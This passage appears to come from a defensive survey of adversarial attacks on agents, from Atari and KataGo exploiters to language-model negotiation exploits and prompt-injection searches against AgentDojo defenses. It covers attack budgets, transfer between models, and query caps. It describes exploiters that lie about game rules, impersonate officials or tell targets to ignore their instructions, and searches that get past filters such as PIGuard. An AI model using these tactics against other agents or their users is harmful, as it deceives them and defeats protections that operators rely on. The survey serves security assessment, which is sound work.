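By 2017 researchers knew that an altered image that fooled one classifier often fooled others. It was less clear whether this would hold in reinforcement learning. Classifiers usually learn from a fixed set of pictures, but an agent's actions determine what it sees during training, so two agents that start from different random weights may have quite different experiences.

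In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues tested this on four Atari games. For each game, they trained agents with three algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C), using five random starting points per algorithm, and kept up to three of the best agents from each set. They used one agent's weights to calculate a small change to the screen image that would make that agent's preferred action less likely, then showed the altered image to a different agent.

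The attack did the most damage when it used the target's own weights, less when it used those of another agent trained by the same algorithm, and the least when it used those of an agent trained by a different algorithm. Even in the last case, it significantly lowered the target's score in most games. When the attack made large changes to a few pixels instead of small changes to every pixel, the weights of an agent trained by a different algorithm usually worked almost as well as the target's own.

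The attacker didn't query the target to prepare the attack, but had to be able to train agents on the same game and alter what the target saw. Huang and colleagues gave all their agents the same network architecture, so the experiment doesn't show how well attacks transfer between different architectures.

### From KataGo to other Go programs

An exploiter that plays as an ordinary opponent needs a whole strategy to transfer, which is harder than confusing an agent for one step. Wang and colleagues tested this by playing their finished KataGo exploiter against two other open-source Go programs, without any retraining:

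| Target | Search steps per move | Exploiter's wins | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | Up to 40,000 | 8 of 132 | 6.1% | 3% to 12% |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 | 5 of 142 | 3.5% | 1% to 8% |

Both programs were probably playing at a superhuman level, and the exploiter loses to amateurs, so it couldn't have won even these few games through ordinary play. The intervals overlap, so the results don't show that either program is safer. An attacker could expect one win in about 16 games against Leela Zero and one in 28 against ELF OpenGo. That rate would be useless in a tournament, but it could be enough if the attacker loses little from each failure and gains a lot from a single success.

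An exploiter that wins even a few games has some successes to learn from, which an untrained one lacks. The original KataGo exploiter won 2.5% of games against the Go program that Tseng and colleagues built with a vision transformer, at 512 search steps. Further training raised its win rate to 78% against much deeper search, and took less than a fifth of the computing time of its original training.

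Exploiters transferred unevenly between versions of KataGo. The cyclic exploiter that beat the latest network also did well against one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against a much earlier one. Further training can also make an exploiter transfer less well. For much of its training, the passing exploiter won more than 90% of games against both the latest network and an older one. By the end, it almost never lost to the latest network, but its win rate against the older one had fallen to about 22%.

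An exploiter trained against a patched target often works on older versions too. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of attack and defense, the exploiters could generally beat the defended program's earlier versions as well. An operator who keeps an old version online may therefore expose it to exploits that attackers develop against newer ones.

### Why the programs share a weakness

KataGo's developer suggested that the weakness came from the convolutional network, which builds its representation of the board from small neighborhoods. Such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and the rule might fail on large loops. The vision transformer isn't restricted to small neighborhoods, yet it had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained it only on games it played against itself, so it couldn't have picked up the weakness from another program's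 games.

That leaves the training method as a likely cause, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out a problem with deep learning more generally. A program that learns by playing itself always faces an opponent with the same blind spots. If neither side can attack a loop effectively, the program rarely loses one, so training does little to correct its misjudgment. A different architecture or private training data therefore may not protect an agent trained the same way as an exploitable one.

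Evidence from other tasks is thinner. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that simulated humans trained to disrupt one robot often harmed others too, and in at least one case did more damage than an attacker trained against the robot being tested. In the pursuit game in *SUB-PLAY* (2024), exploiters playing as prey still worked when the limits on what they could see changed moderately. Against predators that followed hand-written rules, they reduced collisions but not the rate at which they were caught. Peng and colleagues, who used bystanders to attack agents, left transfer between training algorithms to future work.

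### Why a person transferred the exploit better

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among Wang's co-authors, learned the cyclic exploit by studying records of the exploiter's games. Without computer help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a bot unconnected to the research team and then the strongest available on the KGS server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot three, five and then nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with a nine-stone advantage would be almost certain to beat any opponent.

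Pelrine also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 search steps per move. Other players used the exploit against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. The research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, also lists Golaxy as vulnerable. FineArt and Golaxy are closed-source, so outsiders can't download them to practice on, but Tseng and colleagues think they probably follow the same design principles as the open programs. People can copy other exploits too. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, Pelrine later learned the attack in which KataGo gives away two stones, and beat KataGo with it.

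The exploiter did much worse than Pelrine against other programs partly because of its search. The search predicts an opponent's replies using KataGo's network, so against Leela Zero it kept planning for moves that Leela Zero didn't play. Giving the search a copy of Leela Zero's network would show how much this matters, but would require gray-box access to Leela Zero.

An experienced Go player suggested another reason in a comment on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, the research team's summary of the attack. The player wrote that all the neural Go programs misjudge the same final positions but choose differently among moves that look almost equally good. The exploiter had learned sequences that suited KataGo's usual moves and left openings that it was unlikely to take. A different program might take one by accident, without detecting the danger. Human players who reached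 a winning position usually closed off such openings.

Small differences like these add up over a game. Suppose an attack takes 40 moves to set up, and the opponent's reply to each move has a 7% chance of ruining it. The attack then works in only 0.93⁴⁰, or about 5%, of games. If a more careful player cuts the chance to 0.2% per move, the attack works in about 92%.

This explanation comes from watching games rather than from an experiment. The same player noted that most people are much less reliable than the exploiter at setting up the loop against KataGo because they have practiced less. Pelrine's results therefore show only what a skilled attacker can do.

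### Learning from recorded games

An attacker with no similar agent may still have recordings of the target. In the Harvard thesis *Efficient and Insidious Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Casper (2021) trained football exploiters against an imitation of the target and then used them against the real one. In this setup, the attacker knows how the target earns rewards and has recordings of its normal play, but can't test what it would have done in other situations.

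As in Bui and colleagues' attack, the imitation was trained to fool a second network. It also learned from the rewards in the recordings, to help it keep playing sensible football after a mistake. It trained for 3 million steps, equivalent to 1,000 full games. By then, its most likely action, out of 19 possible, matched the target's 67% of the time. The exploiters trained against the imitation for 10 million steps and then against the target for 5 million.

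They were already playing well against the target when the second stage began. This suggests that recordings can replace much of the usual training against the target, but the evidence is weak for two reasons:

- Casper ran only two trials.
- The targets were poor players. Exploiters trained directly against one target did about as well against the other, so practice against any opponent might have helped as much as practice against the imitation.

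A better test would use stronger targets and include exploiters that practiced against an unrelated agent.

Casper also tried to infer how much the target valued each action in each situation. This could help an attacker because, in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a situation that is bad for the target is equally good for the exploiter. The value Q of taking action a in situation s should satisfy, on average,

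Q(s, a) = r(s) + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. Recordings contain everything in this equation except Q and γ, and the attacker can choose a value for γ. Casper's method, BAQE, builds the relation into the network that judges the imitation.

BAQE's imitations matched the target's most likely action only 27% and 36% of the time in the two trials. Casper suggests that the method may have failed because it assumes the target acts to maximize the known reward, which a trained agent may not do. Exploiters that received BAQE's predictions as extra inputs seemed to learn somewhat faster, but results varied too much across two trials to confirm this. These exploiters also trained against the real target throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker can use inferred values to avoid querying it.

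### When an attacker can't see the target's actions

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) describes a "no-box" attacker who sees the target's situation at each step but not its actions. The attack uses more access than the name suggests. The attacker alters the target's observations and runs the target at every step of training, so recordings alone would not be enough.

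The attacker tries to make a simulated robot arm do the opposite of its task, such as closing a window when it has learned to open one. The attacker supplies 20 example episodes of the desired behavior, though four work nearly as well. A network compares the robot's movements with the examples, and the attack learns to alter the robot's observations so that its movements resemble them. The table shows average scores on the attacker's chosen task.

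| Attacker's chosen task | Agent trained for that task | Attack without seeing actions | Attack that sees actions | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a window | 4,543 | 4,036 | 3,962 | 947 |
| Close a drawer | 4,868 | 4,626 | 4,760 | 1,069 |
| Unlock a door | 4,690 | 3,123 | 3,336 | 391 |
| Open a window | 4,508 | 557 | 566 | 322 |

Hiding the actions made little difference. Yamabe and colleagues explain that nothing in these tasks happens by chance, so the change from one situation to the next reveals enough about what the robot did. Removing the moves from a published Go archive would likewise protect nothing, because anyone can work them out from successive board positions. Hiding actions might help more where many actions could lead to the same result.

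The four example episodes show what the attacker wants rather than how the target behaves, so they are not a query budget. An assessor would need to count the steps on which the attack ran the target during training.

### Checking for transfer before relying on a query limit

An assessor can start by listing agents that an attacker could practice on. These include earlier public versions of the target, any open model it was built from, and open agents trained by the same method for the same task. The assessor can then look for known exploits against any of them, including those their developers have patched.

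The assessor should also find out which of the target's games are public. An attacker can use ordinary games to help train an imitation of the target, but a few games in which someone beat it with a strange strategy may be more dangerous, because a skilled person can learn the strategy from them.

The assessor can then run a transfer test on a private copy of the target. The test should include exploiters saved at several points during training, since the final one may be too specialized. Even if every exploiter loses every game, the target may still have the weakness. A patched KataGo beat the original cyclic exploiter in all 50 games of one test, but a retrained version later won 47% of its games against the same network. The assessor should let each exploiter continue training against the copy and count how many moves the copy has to make before the exploiter reaches a chosen win rate.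 The assessor should also give a skilled person the exploiters' game records and some time to practice.

Suppose an exploiter needs 20 million target moves to train from scratch, but only 500,000 if it first practices on a similar agent. A limit of 2 million moves would stop only the attacker who trains from scratch. If the exploit works without adaptation, or a person can copy it, the attacker needs only enough access to carry out the attack.

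## Language-model agents as targets

The exploiters in simulated sports and Go started out playing at random and lost almost every early episode. An attacker can start from a much better position against an agent built on a language model. Because the target reads and writes ordinary language, any capable language model can already follow the rules of a negotiation, make a sensible offer, and suggest plausible ways to mislead the target before sending any queries. In the formula for the search floor, this reduces |Π|, the number of strategies worth trying, from the number of possible strings of text to perhaps a few dozen.

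An attacker may be able to develop an exploiter without training any model's weights. A language model can write several sets of instructions for the exploiter, try each against the target, keep the most successful and write variations on them.

*Learning to Inject*, by Chen and colleagues, trains a small language model to write attacks and compares this full method with an untrained version that generates many attempts and keeps the best. On simulated banking tasks, training raised the success rate against GPT-4.1-nano only slightly, from 90.5% to 97.7%. Against the more resistant GPT-5-nano, it roughly doubled the rate, from 17.4% to 36.6%.

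### A small model that learned to mislead a larger one

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained exploiters to play a negotiation game. Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message and then asks for a number of coins. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

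Two players who are honest and give every coin to whoever values it more average 50 points each per round. If both always ask for all ten coins, they average 27.5 each.

The target was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. The exploiter started as Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters, about one seventeenth as many as the target. It did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit the target, and the gap between their scores kept growing. In one tactic, the exploiter claimed that its losing hand had won and that GPT-OSS-120B should therefore ask for fewer coins, and GPT-OSS-120B went along with this.

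Each training step used a batch of 64. If that means 64 complete games, exploitation began after

50 × 64 = 3,200 games

or 32,000 rounds. The target sends a message and a request for coins in each round, so this is about 64,000 replies. Gleave and colleagues' simulated robots trained for at least 40,000 episodes, although that was a complete training run and 3,200 games is only the point at which the exploiter pulled ahead.

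Piche and colleagues repeated the attack on GPT-5 nano, a closed model available to them only through OpenAI's paid interface. Exploitation began after about 150 steps, or 9,600 games if the batch size was the same. The full run cost about $300. They ran it only once because of the cost and the interface's rate limits, so there is little evidence of how much the number of games would vary between runs. GPT-5 nano also used low reasoning effort, and neither experiment tested whether more reasoning would help the target notice false claims about the rules.

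### An agent that resisted

Piche and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter agent that this kind of attack failed to exploit. They used a method called Advantage Alignment, which changes how strongly training reinforces each action. An action's advantage A is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average result. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment uses

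A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) · A₁(k)

where A₂ is the other player's advantage, t is the current round, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the added term. The sum measures how well the agent has done in recent rounds. If it has done well, training favors actions that help the other player. If it has done badly, training favors actions that hurt them. The agent learns to cooperate with a cooperative partner and retaliate against a greedy one.

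In eight runs, new exploiters trained against fixed agents of this kind could not get ahead and learned to cooperate instead. Against opponents that had already learned to be greedy, the agents averaged 26.2 points a round to the opponents' 30.0. Agents trained only to maximize the two players' combined score did far worse against greedy opponents, averaging 17.5 points to the opponents' 50.6.

The defense depends on retaliation, so it can work only if the target meets the same opponent repeatedly and remembers what happened. It would not protect an agent that negotiates only once with each opponent. The training was also unreliable. Two of the eight agents became greedy themselves, and all three attempts to train a different base model, Olmo 3, failed and produced garbled output.

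### Searching for profitable prompts

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, attacked language models without training an exploiter. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who attacked KataGo.) GPT-5.2 played the opponent, and an automated search looked for instructions that would raise the opponent's profit. The search's only feedback was that profit in each episode.

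In their bargaining game, two players divide 100 points, and each has a private cost of 30. A deal therefore creates 40 points of profit to share. If they don't agree within ten turns, both get zero. The search ran separately against each of six targets, and the researchers then tested the result in 20 new episodes:

| Target | Attacker's profit before the search | Attacker's profit after | Target's profit after | Target's profit with a hardened prompt |
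|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

The attacker gained between 18.85 and 44.50 points. All six targets lost points on average, although each could have guaranteed itself a score of zero by refusing every deal. GPT-OSS-120B typically accepted 5 of the 100 points, which left it 25 points short of its costs.

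The average for GPT-5.2 combines episodes that ended without a deal and episodes in which it made a deal and lost points. Every deal creates 40 points of profit, but the two sides' averages add up to only 26, so about 65% of episodes must have ended in a deal. If both averages come from the same 20 episodes, GPT-5.2 made no deal in seven and lost about 20 points in each of the other 13. An attacker who could restart after each failure would have about a 96% chance of getting a deal within three tries, assuming the tries were independent.

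The search also raised the attacker's profit against all six targets in the other three games. The gains were 6 to 23 points in a sealed-bid auction, 19 to 31 in a sale between a buyer and a seller, and 10 to 56 in a game where two players share the cost of a project. In the cost-sharing game, GPT-OSS-120B paid the whole cost of 100 points for a project worth 70 to it.

Some of the attacker's tactics were ordinary hard bargaining, such as extreme opening offers and false deadlines. In others, it lied about how the game calculated profit or impersonated an official. Wang and colleagues say the attacker relied mainly on negotiation tactics rather than attempts to override the target's instructions, but in several of their examples the attacker does tell the target to ignore them. A filter that looks only for such commands would miss the other tactics.

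### How many episodes the search used

The search starts with P₀ prompts and writes L variations of each. It plays K episodes with every variation, keeps the M most profitable and repeats the process for I rounds. The total number of episodes is

L × K × (P₀ + (I − 1) × M)

Wang and colleagues used L = 3, M = 4 and I = 5, which gives 3 × K × (P₀ + 16) episodes. They don't report K or P₀. With one starting prompt (P₀ = 1), the search would take 255 episodes if K were 5 and 1,020 if K were 20, the number they used in the final test. The target takes at most five of the ten turns in an episode, so 1,020 episodes would include at most 5,100 target turns.

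That is less than a tenth of the 64,000 replies in Piche and colleagues' attack on GPT-OSS-120B. The games differ, and Piche and colleagues used a much weaker model as the exploiter, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing training with search. But an operator who bases a query limit on the number of queries needed to train an exploiter could easily set it too high to stop a prompt search.

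The minimum number of episodes an attacker needs to distinguish a real gain from luck is low for language-model agents too. Results against GPT-5.2 varied the most, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25 to 53 for the attacker's average profit. Even so, about ten episodes would be enough to detect a gain of 19 points if the attacker already knew the usual profit. Results against the other targets varied much less, so one or two episodes could be enough.

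### Hardened prompts and retrained attackers

Wang and colleagues then used the attacks to improve the targets. They collected the most damaging episodes, had each target model summarize its mistakes as a short list of rules, and added the rules to that model's prompt. Against the same attacker, every target's average profit in the bargaining game became positive. The average profit across targets also became positive in the sale and the shared project. In the auction, the attacker no longer won with very low bids.

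This falls well short of full protection. Before the search, the attacker scored about 20 of the 40 points available, leaving up to 20 for the target. The hardened targets scored only 1.55 to 9.30 points.

The attacker in this test also had no chance to adapt. Wang and colleagues give no figures, but say preliminary evidence suggests that the hardened targets resist a new search in most settings, while a minority need further rounds of attack and defense. KataGo's patches didn't stop retrained exploiters, so an operator should run a new search against the hardened agent before relying on it.

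### Query budgets in prompt-injection research

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email or an invoice, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. The attacker only has to place the text where the agent will read it. Most of the experiments below use AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. Their budgets are measured in episodes, and a single episode may involve many calls to the underlying model.

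*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite the hidden text. The model is given each earlier version's success rate, proposes reasons for the failures and writes a new version. It does this six times for each attacker goal. AgentDojo's banking, travel and messaging tasks give 389 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. If each new text ran once in every combination that includes its goal, the search used about 2,300 episodes, excluding tests of the starting texts.

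Ma and colleagues gave four earlier attacks the same number of episodes. The table shows how often the GPT-4o-mini-based agent did what the attacker wanted. The fixed text comes with AgentDojo and needs no queries to prepare. DataFilter and PIGuard remove suspicious text before the agent reads it, and Progent restricts the actions the agent can take.

| Defense | Fixed text | Best earlier attack at the same budget | AutoDojo |
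|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 23.1% | 52.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 5.7% | 33.4% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 18.1% | 28.0% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 5.1% | 7.7% |

PIGuard blocked the fixed text every time, but a small search got past it in more than a quarter of cases. The earlier attacks, two of which train a model by reinforcement learning, did worse than the fixed text in the other three rows. An attacker limited to too few episodes for training may therefore still have enough for a search.

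The comparison somewhat favors AutoDojo, because AutoDojo started from texts produced by two of its rivals. Ma and colleagues also repeated the comparison with the two trained attackers at the budgets their developers had used. For one of them, PISmith, that meant 7 attacker goals × 40 user tasks × 10 passes × 16 attempts, or 44,800 episodes. PISmith improved substantially, but AutoDojo still did best against eight defenses.

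Extra rounds of search raised AutoDojo's success rate against PIGuard only slightly, from 26.0% after two rounds to 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. An operator who limited the attacker to two rounds instead of twelve would have prevented fewer than a sixth of the successful attacks.

More information didn't always help the attacker. When Ma and colleagues gave the search the reason each attempt had failed and the PIGuard filter's internal scores, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The search concentrated on getting text past the filter and became worse at getting the agent to act. An attacker could ignore the extra information, so the drop reflects poor use of access rather than protection from revealing the scores.

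### Searching for each task or training once

Chen and colleagues allow up to 260 episodes for each combination of a user's task and an attacker's goal, which takes about an hour and a half on one GPU. When every attempt fails, they get feedback by asking another language model which of two failed texts looks closer to working. These comparisons require no extra queries to the target, and on the banking tasks they raised the success rate against GPT-5-nano from 25.0% to 36.6%.

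Across all 949 combinations in AgentDojo, the method succeeded in 58.0% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5% against GPT-5-nano, compared with 23.6% and 1.6% for the best fixed texts. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, it succeeded in 21.9% of a small set of difficult cases. These figures appear to count a case as a success if any attempt within the budget worked. An attacker who tried cases at random against GPT-5-nano would therefore use about 2,000 episodes on failed cases for every success.

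In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained one attacking model and reused it on new tasks. They trained it against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a smaller hardened model, using 100 question-answering examples. The attacker made 15 attempts per example in each of ten passes, which required 15,000 model replies. It then succeeded on its first attempt 87% of the time across 13 sets of questions and documents.

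For an attacker with only one task in mind, training a reusable model would take far more episodes than a search. Using PISmith's 44,800 training episodes and allowing ten attempts per task afterwards, training once uses fewer episodes than Chen and colleagues' full budget when the number of tasks m satisfies

44,800 + 10m < 260m, or m > 179

This leaves out differences in success rates, which may favor training. PISmith succeeded against GPT-5-nano on the first attempt in 24% of AgentDojo cases, about twice the rate Chen and colleagues reached with up to 260 attempts. But PISmith writes the whole hidden text, while Chen and colleagues only add a short ending to a fixed message, so the difference doesn't come from training alone.

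An attacker can also practice on a model that is neither the target nor an imitation of it. Chen and colleagues developed five attack texts against GPT-5-nano, using at most 1,300 episodes in total, and tried them on other models. With one attacker goal and 16 banking tasks, the texts succeeded 45.0% of the time against GPT-4o-mini but 1.7% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The choice of target often matters more than the budget. With no added defense, AutoDojo succeeded in 52.4% of cases against GPT-4o-mini, 8.7% against GPT-5.4-mini and 1.8% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Developers have also started to use trained attackers. According to Yin and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and reports several times fewer failures on its hardest test of direct prompt injection. Success rates against an older model therefore don't reliably predict those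 against a newer one, and an operator should repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes.

### Success by number of attempts

Most published success rates give the attacker one attempt per task. A real attacker can often try again and may need to succeed only once. Yin and colleagues report both a one-attempt rate and the share of tasks on which at least one of ten attempts worked:

| Target on AgentDojo | One attempt | Ten attempts |
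|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 64% | 81% |
| GPT-5-nano | 24% | 38% |
| GPT-5-nano, attacker trained on more varied tasks | 52% | 75% |

At least one of ten attempts against GPT-5-nano succeeded 38% of the time, compared with the 94% expected if every attempt had the same independent 24% chance of working. Some tasks are evidently much easier to attack than others, so repeated attempts often fail on the same difficult tasks. Ma and colleagues found that, against GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, AutoDojo succeeded in 54% of cases where the user had told the agent to do whatever a document asked, but only 17% of cases where the user had spelled out the whole task.

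Two points on the curve can't show how much further it will rise. Suppose 38% of tasks are vulnerable, with each attempt on them working 63% of the time, and the rest are completely safe. This matches both GPT-5-nano figures. So does a very different target, on which every attempt works for 22% of tasks and each attempt has a 2.3% chance of working for the rest:

| Assumption | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
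|---|---|---|---|
| Every task equally vulnerable | 24% | 94% | 100% |
| Some tasks vulnerable, the rest safe | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| Some tasks always fail, the rest slightly vulnerable | 24% | 38% | 92% |

A limit of ten attempts would make no difference in the second row but would prevent most of the eventual successes in the third. An operator can tell these cases apart by testing each task in a sample at least 100 times and recording the results for each task. If a few tasks account for nearly all the failures, fixing or removing them may help more than limiting attempts.

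A curve that levels off shows only that the attacker used has run out of useful attempts. Training PISmith on more varied tasks doubled its ten-attempt success rate against GPT-5-nano without any change to the target. The tester should therefore use several attackers, including at least one that adapts to the defense.

A low success rate per attempt can also be misleading when an agent serves many people. If an attack works 1% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who shows the same text to 300 users' agents has a 95% chance of at least one success. If success depends on the task instead, repeating the attack on a resistant task is useless, but the attacker can move on to other users whose tasks are more vulnerable.

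The number of attempts also has to include preparation. PISmith's one-attempt success rate is measured after tens of thousands of training episodes, so it describes a single query to the target only if the attacker trained on something else. The attacker must also be able to recognize a success. An attacker who redirects a payment can see the money arrive, but one who wants an agent to delete a file may never find out whether it did. In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, the attacker also learns whether the agent completed the user's original task, which an outsider usually can't see. An operator should count only the feedback a real attacker would get and the attempts they could make before someone stopped them or further queries cost too much to be worthwhile.

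## Limiting how much access an attacker gets

The most direct limit is a daily cap on the number of episodes or messages per account. A cap slows any attack that learns from the target, but it can't stop an exploit that someone developed on a different agent.

### Caps on volume

Suppose an attacker had to play the Go exploiter's 1.01 million training games against a hosted agent, and each game took half an hour. Playing them one after another would take 505,000 hours, or about 58 years, but 1,000 accounts playing around the clock would finish in 21 days.

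In general,

days = episodes / (accounts × episodes per account per day)

An account that never stops can play 48 half-hour games a day. If the operator caps each account at ten, an attacker with 1,000 accounts needs 101 days instead of 21 to play the same number of games, and finishing in 21 days takes about 4,800 accounts. Few honest players would notice the cap, since ten games take five hours.

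The same cap does much less against attacks that need fewer episodes. The table uses budgets from earlier experiments and estimates, with ten episodes per account per day:

| Attack | Episodes | 1 account | 100 accounts | 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a finished exploit | 20 | 2 days | Under a day | Under a day |
| Prompt search in a bargaining game | 1,020 | 102 days | 1 day | Under a day |
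| Exploiter for a simulated runner | 40,000 | 11 years | 40 days | 4 days |
| Cyclic exploit in Go | 1.01 million | 277 years | 2.8 years | 101 days |

These times optimistically assume that an attacker learns as much from games played at the same time as from games played one after another. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that collecting eight times as much data before each update made early training of OpenAI Five, a system that plays the team video game Dota 2, only about 2.5 times faster. An attacker who spreads training over many accounts may therefore finish sooner but use more episodes in total.

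An operator can also cap the whole service instead of each account. A server that runs at most 100 half-hour games at once can host 4,800 a day, so the Go attack would take at least 210 days even if the attacker played in every game. This limit holds no matter how many accounts the attacker has, but honest users have to wait whenever the server is full.

### How many accounts one attacker can hold

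A cap on each account works only as well as the check on who holds the accounts. Several campaigns to copy language models tested such checks in 2026. In these campaigns, which the laboratories call distillation attacks, a company trains its own model on answers collected from a rival's model. The company wants to copy the rival model's abilities rather than beat it, but an attacker building a surrogate needs the same kind of data.

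Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. But Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Larger campaigns followed. Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* dates that campaign to April 22 to June 5. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges and gave figures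 for other companies. Dividing exchanges by accounts and days shows how hard each account worked:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | Up to 860 |
| Zhipu, June | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 282 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
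| Moonshot, requests passed on from its own customers | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |

The Zhipu figure is right only if all the exchanges Anthropic counted in that part of the campaign went through the 273 accounts. The rates are also averages, so some accounts will have been much busier.

In three of the five rows, the average account sent no more messages than a programmer might send in a morning. A cap of 100 exchanges a day would not have affected the average account in Alibaba's spring campaign. It would have affected the busiest day, but 30,000 accounts could have sent the same traffic under the cap, and the spring campaign had already used 25,000. A cap low enough to stop these campaigns would have locked out many paying customers.

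Closing accounts helped only briefly. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had found a single network running more than 20,000 accounts at once.

Identity checks make it harder to get additional accounts. Anthropic can now require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse, and bans those who fail. Honest users who are checked lose some time and privacy, and those without suitable documents may lose access. Checking only some accounts spares most people this trouble. Operators can also look for suspicious patterns in queries. Google reports that its systems recognized, in real time, a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini.

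An attacker can get some data without using their own accounts, so query caps on those accounts don't limit how much they get this way. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from outside vendors.

All the Claude figures come from Anthropic, which cites the campaigns in support of export controls on chips, and they include only traffic that it detected and traced. The accused companies have far more money than most people who would attack a bargaining agent, but a smaller attacker needs far fewer replies. The small model that learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B began to pull ahead after about 64,000 replies, which 25 accounts could collect in 26 days under a cap of 100 replies a day per account.

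### Four days of open access to OpenAI Five

An operator can also limit how long an agent is available. OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five in April 2019, a few days after the system beat the world champions 2–0. OpenAI knew that clever strategies could exploit its earlier one-against-one bot, and it opened the new system to the public to find out whether it had the same problem. The trial lasted about 78 hours, from 6 p.m. on April 18 to 11:59 p.m. on April 21.

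In that time, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against OpenAI Five, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It won 99.4% of them and lost the other 42 to 29 teams. Its opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some before play had properly started. Excluding those, it lost 42 of 4,117 games, or 1.0%. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) adds that one team won ten games and that only three others won three in a row.

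Ten wins are far too many to be luck at a 1% success rate. The team may have been exceptionally good at ordinary Dota 2, or it may have found a weakness, but the totals don't show which. OpenAI posted results on a public leaderboard, so an easy trick might have spread. Few teams won repeatedly, which suggests that nobody found a trick others could copy within the weekend.

The trial provides much less evidence about trained exploiters. All the teams together played fewer than a fifth as many episodes as an exploiter for a simulated runner needed, and the average team played 2.3 games. A team playing 45-minute games without sleep could have played about 100.

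A program with 1,000 games running at once could have played about 100,000 games in the same 78 hours. A short window therefore limits people strongly but programs only weakly, unless the operator also caps parallel games. It also burdens honest users more than any other limit, because they lose the agent when the window closes. This makes it better suited to demonstrations than to products.

### Giving less in each answer

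Withholding move probabilities, win estimates or explanations makes each query less useful to an attacker. Researchers have measured this effect most carefully for simple classifiers, using counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to an input that would reverse the decision, such as the extra savings a rejected loan applicant would have needed for approval.

*Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) trained copies of classifiers on different kinds of answers, including labels, which give only a yes or no. The table shows how often the copy disagreed with the original on an income-prediction task with 68 input values.

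| What the attacker gets | 5 queries | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for random inputs | 34.2% | 19.2% | 9.5% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Labels for well-chosen inputs | 36.9% | 18.5% | 5.3% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| Labels and counterfactuals for random inputs | 12.4% | 9.5% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 0.006% |

Interpolating between the columns suggests that an attacker who chooses inputs well needs about 450 labels to do as well as with 200 counterfactuals. On this evidence, withholding counterfactuals forces the attacker to make only slightly more than twice as many queries.

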